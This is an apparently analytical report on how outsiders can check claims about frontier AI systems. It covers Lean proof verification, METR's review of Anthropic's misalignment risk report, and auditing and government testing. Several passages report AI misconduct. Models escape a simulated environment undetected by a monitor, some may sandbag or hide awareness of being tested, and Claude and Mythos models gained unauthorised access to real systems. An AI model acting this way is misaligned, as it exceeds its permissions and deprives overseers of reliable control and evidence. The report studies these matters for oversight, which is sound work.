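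Clear rules can increase evaluation awareness, because an instruction that describes how testers will judge an attempt also reveals that the model is being tested. This does little harm when testers want to measure the model's best honest performance, but it can ruin a test of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is grading it. The two kinds of test therefore often need different instructions.

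For its safety tests, UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and tried to make it realistic enough that models would be less likely to recognise it as a test. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found no unprompted sabotage of research in its tests, but it still listed models' growing awareness of being tested as a limitation. Connecting a test to the real internet makes it more realistic, but in July it also gave the agents real people to target.

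Real-time monitoring can limit such damage, although it may become less effective as models improve. In another UK AISI experiment, researchers told models to try to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected version, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complex actions, and UK AISI still considers monitoring useful.

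Reading a model's written reasoning would help testers less if models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about six. Apollo Research (2026) also expects more capable models to become better at concealing that they have recognised a test. Examining a model's internal activity, as Anthropic did, may reveal that the model is aware of a test when it does not say so, but outside testers can do this with a closed model only if its developer gives them access.

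## Checking claimed mathematical results

Cheating and evaluation awareness matter less when a model produces mathematics, because people can check the result without trusting the model. By late 2026 AI systems had proved several famous conjectures, and their developers presented the proofs as evidence of what the models could do. Outsiders have checked claims like these by searching the literature, doing arithmetic, running proof-checking software and serving on expert committees.

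### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public list of the many conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

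An earlier published solution is enough to refute a claim to have solved an open problem, and the references GPT-5 had found were to papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom replied almost at once that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he does not know of a solution. Weil had deleted the post by 22 October, when Olson (2025) wrote about the previous weekend's events in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*. *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, from Particle.news, reports that other OpenAI researchers deleted or revised their posts and acknowledged that the model had located existing papers.

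OpenAI's staff could have anticipated the problem. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, Bloom had changed 111 entries from "open" to "solved", and some of those problems had been solved years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Weil's correction did not contradict Sellke's narrower statement, and finding obscure papers is a useful skill.

Seven months later an internal OpenAI model did disprove a central conjecture in discrete geometry, related to a question Erdős asked in 1946. This time mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, according to MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026).

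### Factoring records that anyone can check

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. The company behind RSA published a series of such products as a public challenge. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, who works for the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits (862 bits). The previous record, RSA-250, was factored in February 2020. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) gives all 130 digits of the larger factor of RSA-260.

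Anyone can check Lu's result by dividing RSA-260 by that factor and seeing whether there is a remainder. Multiplying two 130-digit numbers by hand takes 130 × 130 = 16,900 single-digit multiplications, and a laptop does it almost instantly. Finding the factors is far harder. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook puts the strength of an 862-bit RSA key at 74 bits, making it about as hard to break as a good cipher with 2⁷⁴, or roughly 2 × 10²², possible keys.

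Few tests are as severe as this one, since a wrong factor cannot pass. Nobody can blame the prompt or the grading program for the result, and the check doesn't require trusting Lu. The same check works for RSA-896, which Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored on 19 September, according to PostQuantum's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

The division does not show how anyone found the factors. Scientific American wrote that Lu "seemingly" had not used AI, though it noted conflicting reports from Devin, Cognition's own AI agent. PostQuantum credits Devin with helping him and says that AI agents in both cases adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. That would make the records evidence of engineering skill, not of a new factoring method. Weis also concluded that many organisations with large data centres could now break 1024-bit keys. This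 may well be true, but it is an estimate of costs, which multiplying two primes cannot confirm.

### What Lean verifies

Most theorems can't be checked with a calculation as simple as a division. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and rejects it if any step does not follow from what came before.

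In November 2026, AI models used Lean in proving VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both formulas multiply one number from each row, never using a column twice, and add up the products for every possible choice. The determinant gives some products a minus sign, which allows a shortcut that takes about *n*³ steps for a table with *n* rows. For the permanent, the number of steps in the best known method roughly doubles with each extra row. With 50 rows, the determinant takes about 125,000 steps and the permanent about 10¹⁵.

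VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that can be computed by a circuit of additions and multiplications whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. VNP contains VP and also includes the permanent. Valiant conjectured that no circuit that small computes the permanent, which would mean that the two classes differ. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and the proof there has to use a different polynomial.

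Anthropic released its 70-page proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, with about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI followed 3 hours and 47 minutes later with its own proof and about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Neither proof settles the more famous question of whether P equals NP, which is about ordinary computers.

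### What people still have to confirm

Lean checks the theorem that somebody typed, which may not be the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when *a* = *b* = *c* = 0. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

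A formal statement that is true but too weak is a more dangerous mistake than a false one, because nobody can prove a false statement. For VP ≠ VNP, readers have to check how the code defines a circuit, its size and the two classes. For instance, if the code let circuits use only the constants 0 and 1, Lean would accept a proof of something weaker than Valiant's conjecture.

Reading the definitions is usually much quicker than reading the proof, but it can still take a long time. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate ones.

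In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but readers could easily misread "comes with Lean code" as meaning that the main theorem had been checked.

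In a more prominent example, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in October that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Anthropic's paper discloses that AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed one, and that other instances of the same models reviewed the code. This is better than no comparison, but copies of one model may all misread a definition in the same way.

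People also have to check the axioms, the assumptions that a proof takes for granted. Lean proofs normally rely on three standard axioms. An author could add the desired theorem as a fourth and then "prove" it in one line, or write "sorry", Lean's word for a step left unproved. Either trick is easy to catch, because a single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Comparator, a tool in Lean's online package registry, takes a trusted statement and a list of permitted axioms and checks that the submitted code proves the statement using only those axioms.

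The kernel can contain errors. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in the number of flaws found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, when AI models had become good at finding bugs. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a flaw to skip the real proof, much as models have cheated on other tests. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. The main safeguard is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner has also written a checker that comes with a formal proof of its correctness.

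The most thorough public check so far is of an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the 17-million-line proof on 20 November 2026. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the main library for the Lean proof assistant, so nobody could adjust it to suit the proof.

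*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that within about a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and two tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) logs his own checks. He compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker, written in another programming language, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

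None of this would have caught the Erdős mistake. Lean cannot detect that someone else published an argument first, a point mvidmar has made about another group of OpenAI proofs. Lean would have accepted correct formal versions of all ten solutions that GPT-5 found in the literature.

### The Yang–Mills committee

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together. They had relied on its quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. OpenAI announced such a proof on 26 October 2026. It solves half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

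According to 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI announced three groups of results that day and itself brought in a team of outside "shepherds" for each. The teams were to verify the proof, explain it, check the credit given to earlier work and decide how to release the material. David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California, chairs the Yang–Mills team. The other members are Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the prize problem.

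On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the Lean definitions and problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also checking that the formal proof agreed with the ordinary written one. They left checking the individual steps of the proof to the computer.

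The committee found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relied on. Only specialists could have found either fault. The stronger tests are also better evidence than the original one because OpenAI did not choose them.

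A developer that picks its own reviewers may pick friendly ones. But these reviewers published their criticisms, and on 25 November they released the material they held, so other physicists can check their verdict. They had kept the proof materials private while they worked, which was controversial. They still think a short, fixed delay is useful, but decided that physicists as a whole should set the policy, preferably through a professional society.

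The committee accepted only the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI had also announced a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles. A critic quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, objects that the construction has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it lacks a Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. The committee labelled everything it had not yet reviewed as unassessed.

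### Whether the model did it unaided

A correct proof supports the claim that a model can prove such theorems only if the model found it without a person supplying the key idea. To judge this, outsiders need records of the prompts, the failed attempts, the human help and the cost. One sentence in a prompt might contain the crucial step, and one success is weaker evidence if the developer tried 50 other problems and failed.

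Anthropic's attack on HAWK is one of the better-documented cases. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and a candidate in NIST's public competition for a new US standard. The competition is a government programme of attempted refutation, since NIST publishes the candidates and invites anyone to break them. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers, who had every reason to look for a mistake in the attack, withdrew their scheme the next day.

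The withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack works. The time, cost and number of people are also useful, because they rule out a large team that spent months on the problem. But it is still unclear how much the one researcher contributed. He or she might only have chosen the target and started the model, or might have spotted which of the model's ideas was worth pursuing. The cost of a success should also include the failed attempts. If a developer spent $100,000 attacking each of 20 schemes and broke one, that success would have cost $2 million.

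Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that, according to Anthropic, an internal version of Claude discovered the proof and wrote both the paper and the Lean code, while the company's researchers helped improve the presentation. The evidence for this division of labour is Anthropic's own statement.

The Next Web reported that, according to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents running at the same time took 88 hours, at a cost in the millions of dollars, to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. OpenAI announced the result on a press call before publishing the proof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company later released a write-up with a Lean version,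 claimed less in it than in the announcement, and said it would not claim the Millennium Prize for the problem.

People had contributed a great deal before the agents started. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach the model used, Scientific American reported. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working with Alpöge on a related problem, had put drafts of their project into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. He asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. Staff told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Buckmaster says he is not accusing anyone, and OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents had an early look at the pair's work. Only OpenAI's training records, not a check in Lean, could resolve this question.

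Publishing the model's reasoning is of limited help, because it can leave readers unable to tell where the idea for a proof came from. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, examined an OpenAI proof that begins where his own paper had stopped. He found the accompanying reasoning document "interesting but opaque" because it goes from the problem statement to the right construction in a leap of intuition.

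### What a government tester could add

Volunteers confirmed the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about a day, so governments are not needed to check that these theorems are true. They could at least pay for the work. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) complains that AI companies announce results to win prestige and leave mathematicians to verify or sometimes discredit them without pay or credit. A public body could also appoint reviewers, so that developers would not have to find their own.

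A government tester would be most useful in checking whether a model worked autonomously. It could choose the problems, have experts fix the formal statements in advance, and run a frozen version of the model with no internet access and a complete log. A group of mathematicians has already done something close to the first of these steps with First Proof, a test of ten problems held out from AI developers. OpenAI claimed to have solved six, and Anthropic commented in its February 2026 round-up that the details of how a model solved them "matter a lot". Observed runs would supply those details and, unlike a single published proof, show how often the model fails.

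One such test on the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort could use up a large part of CAISSI's $10 million annual budget, so developers would probably have to provide the computing power. The tester would also need the model that did the work, which in several of these cases was an unreleased internal model.

Most capability claims are harder to check, because they have no equivalent of the factor or the formal proof. A claim to fix 80% of software faults needs a statistical test, and even a single repair is hard to verify, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Hacking claims are closer to mathematical ones, because an attack either gains control of the target or does not. Safety claims are the hardest to check, because a developer has nothing like a factor or a proof to show for them.

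## METR's review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment risk is low

In August 2026 Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley, California, reviewed the argument for this claim and published its conclusion in October.

A government body could do this job with powers that METR lacks. Lawmakers could give it a right to see documents and access that a company cannot withdraw, and they could set penalties for companies that mislead it. METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it. But no minister can force out METR's director the way Weeks tried to force out Astin in 1953.

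### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models up to 15 July. In it, the company rates misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in February, but notes that the evidence could plausibly support the earlier rating. The argument centres on Mythos 5 and an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

A reviewer has to test the premises of such a claim, because nobody can test the claim itself by waiting to see what happens. If the true risk of a catastrophe were 10% a year, nine years out of ten would still pass without one. Anthropic divides its argument into eight numbered claims, most of which support one of three premises.

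Anthropic's first premise is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the abilities a model would need to do serious harm without anyone noticing. One demonstration of a model secretly carrying out a long and harmful plan would refute this. A failed attempt to produce such a demonstration is weak evidence for the premise if the model did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

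In its alignment premise, Anthropic treats three kinds of misalignment separately. It expects little harm from misalignment it already knows about, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances. It considers severe unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely". It would count against this premise if a model did something seriously harmful when it believed nobody was testing it, or if researchers deliberately made a model misaligned and Anthropic's tests failed to notice.

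Anthropic gives four lines of evidence that such misalignment is "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. It says two of these make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. For instance, if models behave well because they recognise tests, that would undermine both the latest test results and Anthropic's good experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation of its argument.

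The remaining premise is that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned. Anthropic reviews records of what its models have done, restricts what they can access and checks their changes to code. If a model is misaligned everywhere, Anthropic considers these controls only "somewhat likely" to work. To refute this premise, testers could plant harmful actions among ordinary ones and show that the controls missed too many.

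### How the premises combine

The risk of a catastrophe is *c* × *m* × *f*, where *c* is the chance that a model could cause one, *m* is the chance that a model with that ability would try, and *f* is the chance that the controls would then fail. The formula shows how much Anthropic's conclusion depends on each premise, though Anthropic does not present its argument this way.

Suppose *c* is 1%, *m* is 5% and *f* is 20%. The risk is then 0.01%, or one in 10,000. A sceptical reviewer who rejected all the evidence about alignment and monitoring might set *m* and *f* to 100%. The risk would then be only 1%, because the model probably could not cause a catastrophe if it tried.

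A more capable model might raise *c* to 60%. The risk would then be 0.6% if the figures for alignment and monitoring are right, but it could be as high as 60% if the reviewer is right to give them no credit. Weak evidence about alignment and monitoring therefore matters much more once a model is capable enough to do the harm.

### What METR saw and concluded

METR's researchers based their review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material the company had removed from the public version. They called the review "relatively lightweight". They could find gaps in the argument and compare the two versions, but they could not check Anthropic's evidence against the original records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it.

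In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

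They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. This is a serious criticism by Mayo's standard, though it does not show that the risk was higher than Anthropic thought.

METR's access helped most clearly with assessing monitoring. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a list of what its monitoring had missed could help an attacker. But the omission made its case look stronger, and outsiders could not have known this without METR.

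### What later searches found

Two sets of incidents are also relevant to Anthropic's premises. One is UK AISI's July hacking test, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. This happened after 15 July, but Mythos 5 is one of the two main models in Anthropic's argument. The incident is strong evidence that the model could act against its testers' intentions. It does not refute Anthropic's claim about severe misalignment that affects a model in all situations, because the behaviour appeared in one kind of hacking task. The behaviour fits better with misalignment that depends on the situation, which Anthropic had said might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected.

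The other incidents happened in hacking tests that Anthropic ran using material from an outside partner. Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

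Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases and disclosed them on 30 July. It missed the fourth, which dated from January, because an AI agent helping with the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered that set in August while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

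The larger search is reassuring, but it was tested on only four known cases. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. These searches also differed from the routine monitoring of Anthropic's internal use of its models, so they provide little evidence of how well that monitoring works. They show that a serious incident could go unnoticed for seven months, and that preparing evidence for an outsider can expose a mistake before the outsider looks at anything.

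Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that the company blamed the faulty setup rather than misaligned goals when it wrote to Congress, and later retreated from this position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The faulty setup explains how the models reached real systems, but it does not settle how they should have behaved once they had evidence that the systems were real.

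Anthropic disclosed other problems itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz lists one case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and another in which the company directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. These disclosures weaken Anthropic's argument about monitoring and alignment, but a company that wanted only to reassure people would probably have left them out.

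### Agreement without adequate evidence

METR had reached a similar verdict five months earlier on another part of Anthropic's safety case. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used Opus 4.6.

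METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse and its framing could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence available since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

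METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because it found better support than Anthropic had offered. This is legitimate, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. However, a news headline that METR "agrees the risk is very low" would give Anthropic credit for an argument METR had rejected.

The better support applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was less reassuring about the models Anthropic had in July. METR still considered the risk of catastrophe low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

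An argument from limited capability stops holding as models improve. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR expected the risk to grow as capabilities advanced. By the time METR published its October review, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, a newer model than those in the August report. A developer could reduce this problem by stating in advance which test result would make it stop relying on limited capability. It would then need stronger evidence about alignment or monitoring before using a model that reached that result.

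### Measuring safeguards by effort

UK AISI tests a different kind of protection, developers' safeguards against misuse, and its method could help here. Its experts record how long it takes them to get past the safeguards, and they look particularly for a "universal jailbreak", a single approach that works on many different harmful requests.

In December 2025, UK AISI reported that its experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had tested. This refuted any claim that those safeguards were unbreakable, but some were much harder to break than others. The experts had needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

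When attackers adapt, the number of hours needed to break a model is a more useful measure than its refusal rate, but it is imprecise. If testers have the same chance of success in every hour and succeed once after seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average time they would need over many searches is about 2 to 280 hours. If two models were equally hard to break and testers searched each once, the times would differ by at least forty-fold, in either direction, about one time in 20. The improvement was therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. A new technique can also suddenly make an old figure obsolete.

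Skilled people could test Anthropic's monitoring in a similar way, by trying to get harmful actions past it and reporting how often they succeeded and how much effort it took. UK AISI has run monitoring experiments of this kind in simulated environments. A published success rate against Anthropic's real controls would let outsiders judge the monitoring premise without seeing the examples the company withheld. It would not show whether a future model could get past the controls in ways that people had missed.

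### Anthropic's response

Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all of its conclusions. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic published its main answer to concerns about outside scrutiny, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company announced it was giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, and said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and developers understand about a company's systems.

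The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms for METR's six researchers. The terms address several weaknesses of the earlier arrangement.

| | October review | Access announced on 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Anthropic's internal risk report | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, and conversations with staff |
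| Right to block publication | Yes | No |
| Right to redact | Any part of the review | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures |
| METR's right to comment on redactions | Not relevant, as there were none | Yes, if it does not reveal what Anthropic removed |

The new terms address the lack of access more than they address METR's findings. A team inside the company could examine whether the monitoring works, but its presence does not improve the monitoring or provide the missing evidence of alignment.

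### What a rigorous audit would require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices, based on secure access to confidential information. Three of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, whose October review did not meet this proposed standard.

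The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation, whereas at lower levels they can mostly judge only a particular system. The paper recommends level 1, the best of current practice, for frontier developers generally. It recommends level 2, which gives auditors more access to confidential information, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

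At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even in a good audit today, auditors have to assume some honesty on the company's part, including when a developer calls the evaluation "independent". METR had to assume a great deal of honesty in its October review. The new arrangement seems closer to level 2, though that will depend on what the team can see in practice.

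Auditors would need access to model internals, training processes, staff, and records of computing use and governance, and they would choose their own measures and criteria. Otherwise, a developer that writes the argument, picks the evidence and runs the tests can leave out the possibility that most needs testing, and a reviewer who receives only the finished report may not notice.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop a company from choosing an auditor for its leniency. Developers could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The paper also proposes an organisation to oversee the auditors, like the US board that inspects the auditors of public companies. The organisation could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve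 its standards.

To address the expiry problem, the proposal would also require every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. Under this rule, METR's agreement that risk was low might have lapsed when Anthropic began using a substantially more capable model, even if nobody had found a mistake in the original judgement.

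Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks talk of verification is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses and gather new evidence, as scientists do. Her objection applies well to a word like "low", which two people can accept while imagining very different risks. It applies less to narrower claims, such as a claim about the share of planted attacks that a monitoring system catches. Investigators could produce the evidence Cotra wants by testing these narrower claims first.

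### Confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. Anthropic says that some of its evidence is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Brundage and colleagues accept this and would let auditors publish a summary while giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Cotra objects that outsiders who see only an evaluator's judgement cannot tell whether the evaluator did a good job. She wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that developers can learn from one another's safety work.

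METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), illustrates both positions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. That aim is sensible for a company worried about the speed of AI progress, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its lead. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

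Confidential access still gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was probably true but misleading, and nobody outside could have corrected it from the published report.

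### Dependence on goodwill

METR's work has depended heavily on developers. For its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also had 10 working days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

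*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat "No". Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to investors in Anthropic, and objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors have legal authority.

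The objection about legal power is correct, and no contract with a willing developer can fully answer it. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate twice in 2026, and its October review appeared while Anthropic still had a right to veto it, which weakens the suggestion that METR is too friendly to criticise the company. But a veto can make a reviewer more cautious even if nobody uses it. Social ties could also matter most in the final judgement that the risk is low despite poor evidence, which is the part of the review that outsiders find hardest to check. A second review by people without those ties would be the best way to find out whether they affected that judgement.

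### The shortage of reviewers

METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and Anthropic has thousands. The six researchers inside Anthropic cannot follow everything the company does, so they will have to choose which claims to examine and will depend on its staff to point out problems. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

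More reviewers would help only if they were qualified. They need to understand how a model's behaviour can make test results misleading, and many people with that knowledge work for AI companies or used to. Strict rules on independence would therefore exclude many of the few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors in different specialities and letting several organisations combine their expertise on one audit. They also warn that expanding auditing too quickly could reduce it to box-ticking.

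## The classified US testing framework and the EU's inspection powers

METR depends on developers' permission, but governments can demand access by law. In 2026 the US government built a voluntary system around classified tests, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained legal powers to inspect models and fine their developers. How well either system can refute a developer's claims depends on who chooses the test, who may refuse it and who sees the result.

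### Agreements with five developers

By May 2026 five developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024. The Commerce Department then added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

No developer had to sign an agreement, and the public had no right to the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. On 5 May, the Commerce Department posted a page explaining that CAISI would check the three new companies' models for cyber, military and other national security risks. It later took the page down, according to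 The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

### Executive Order 14409

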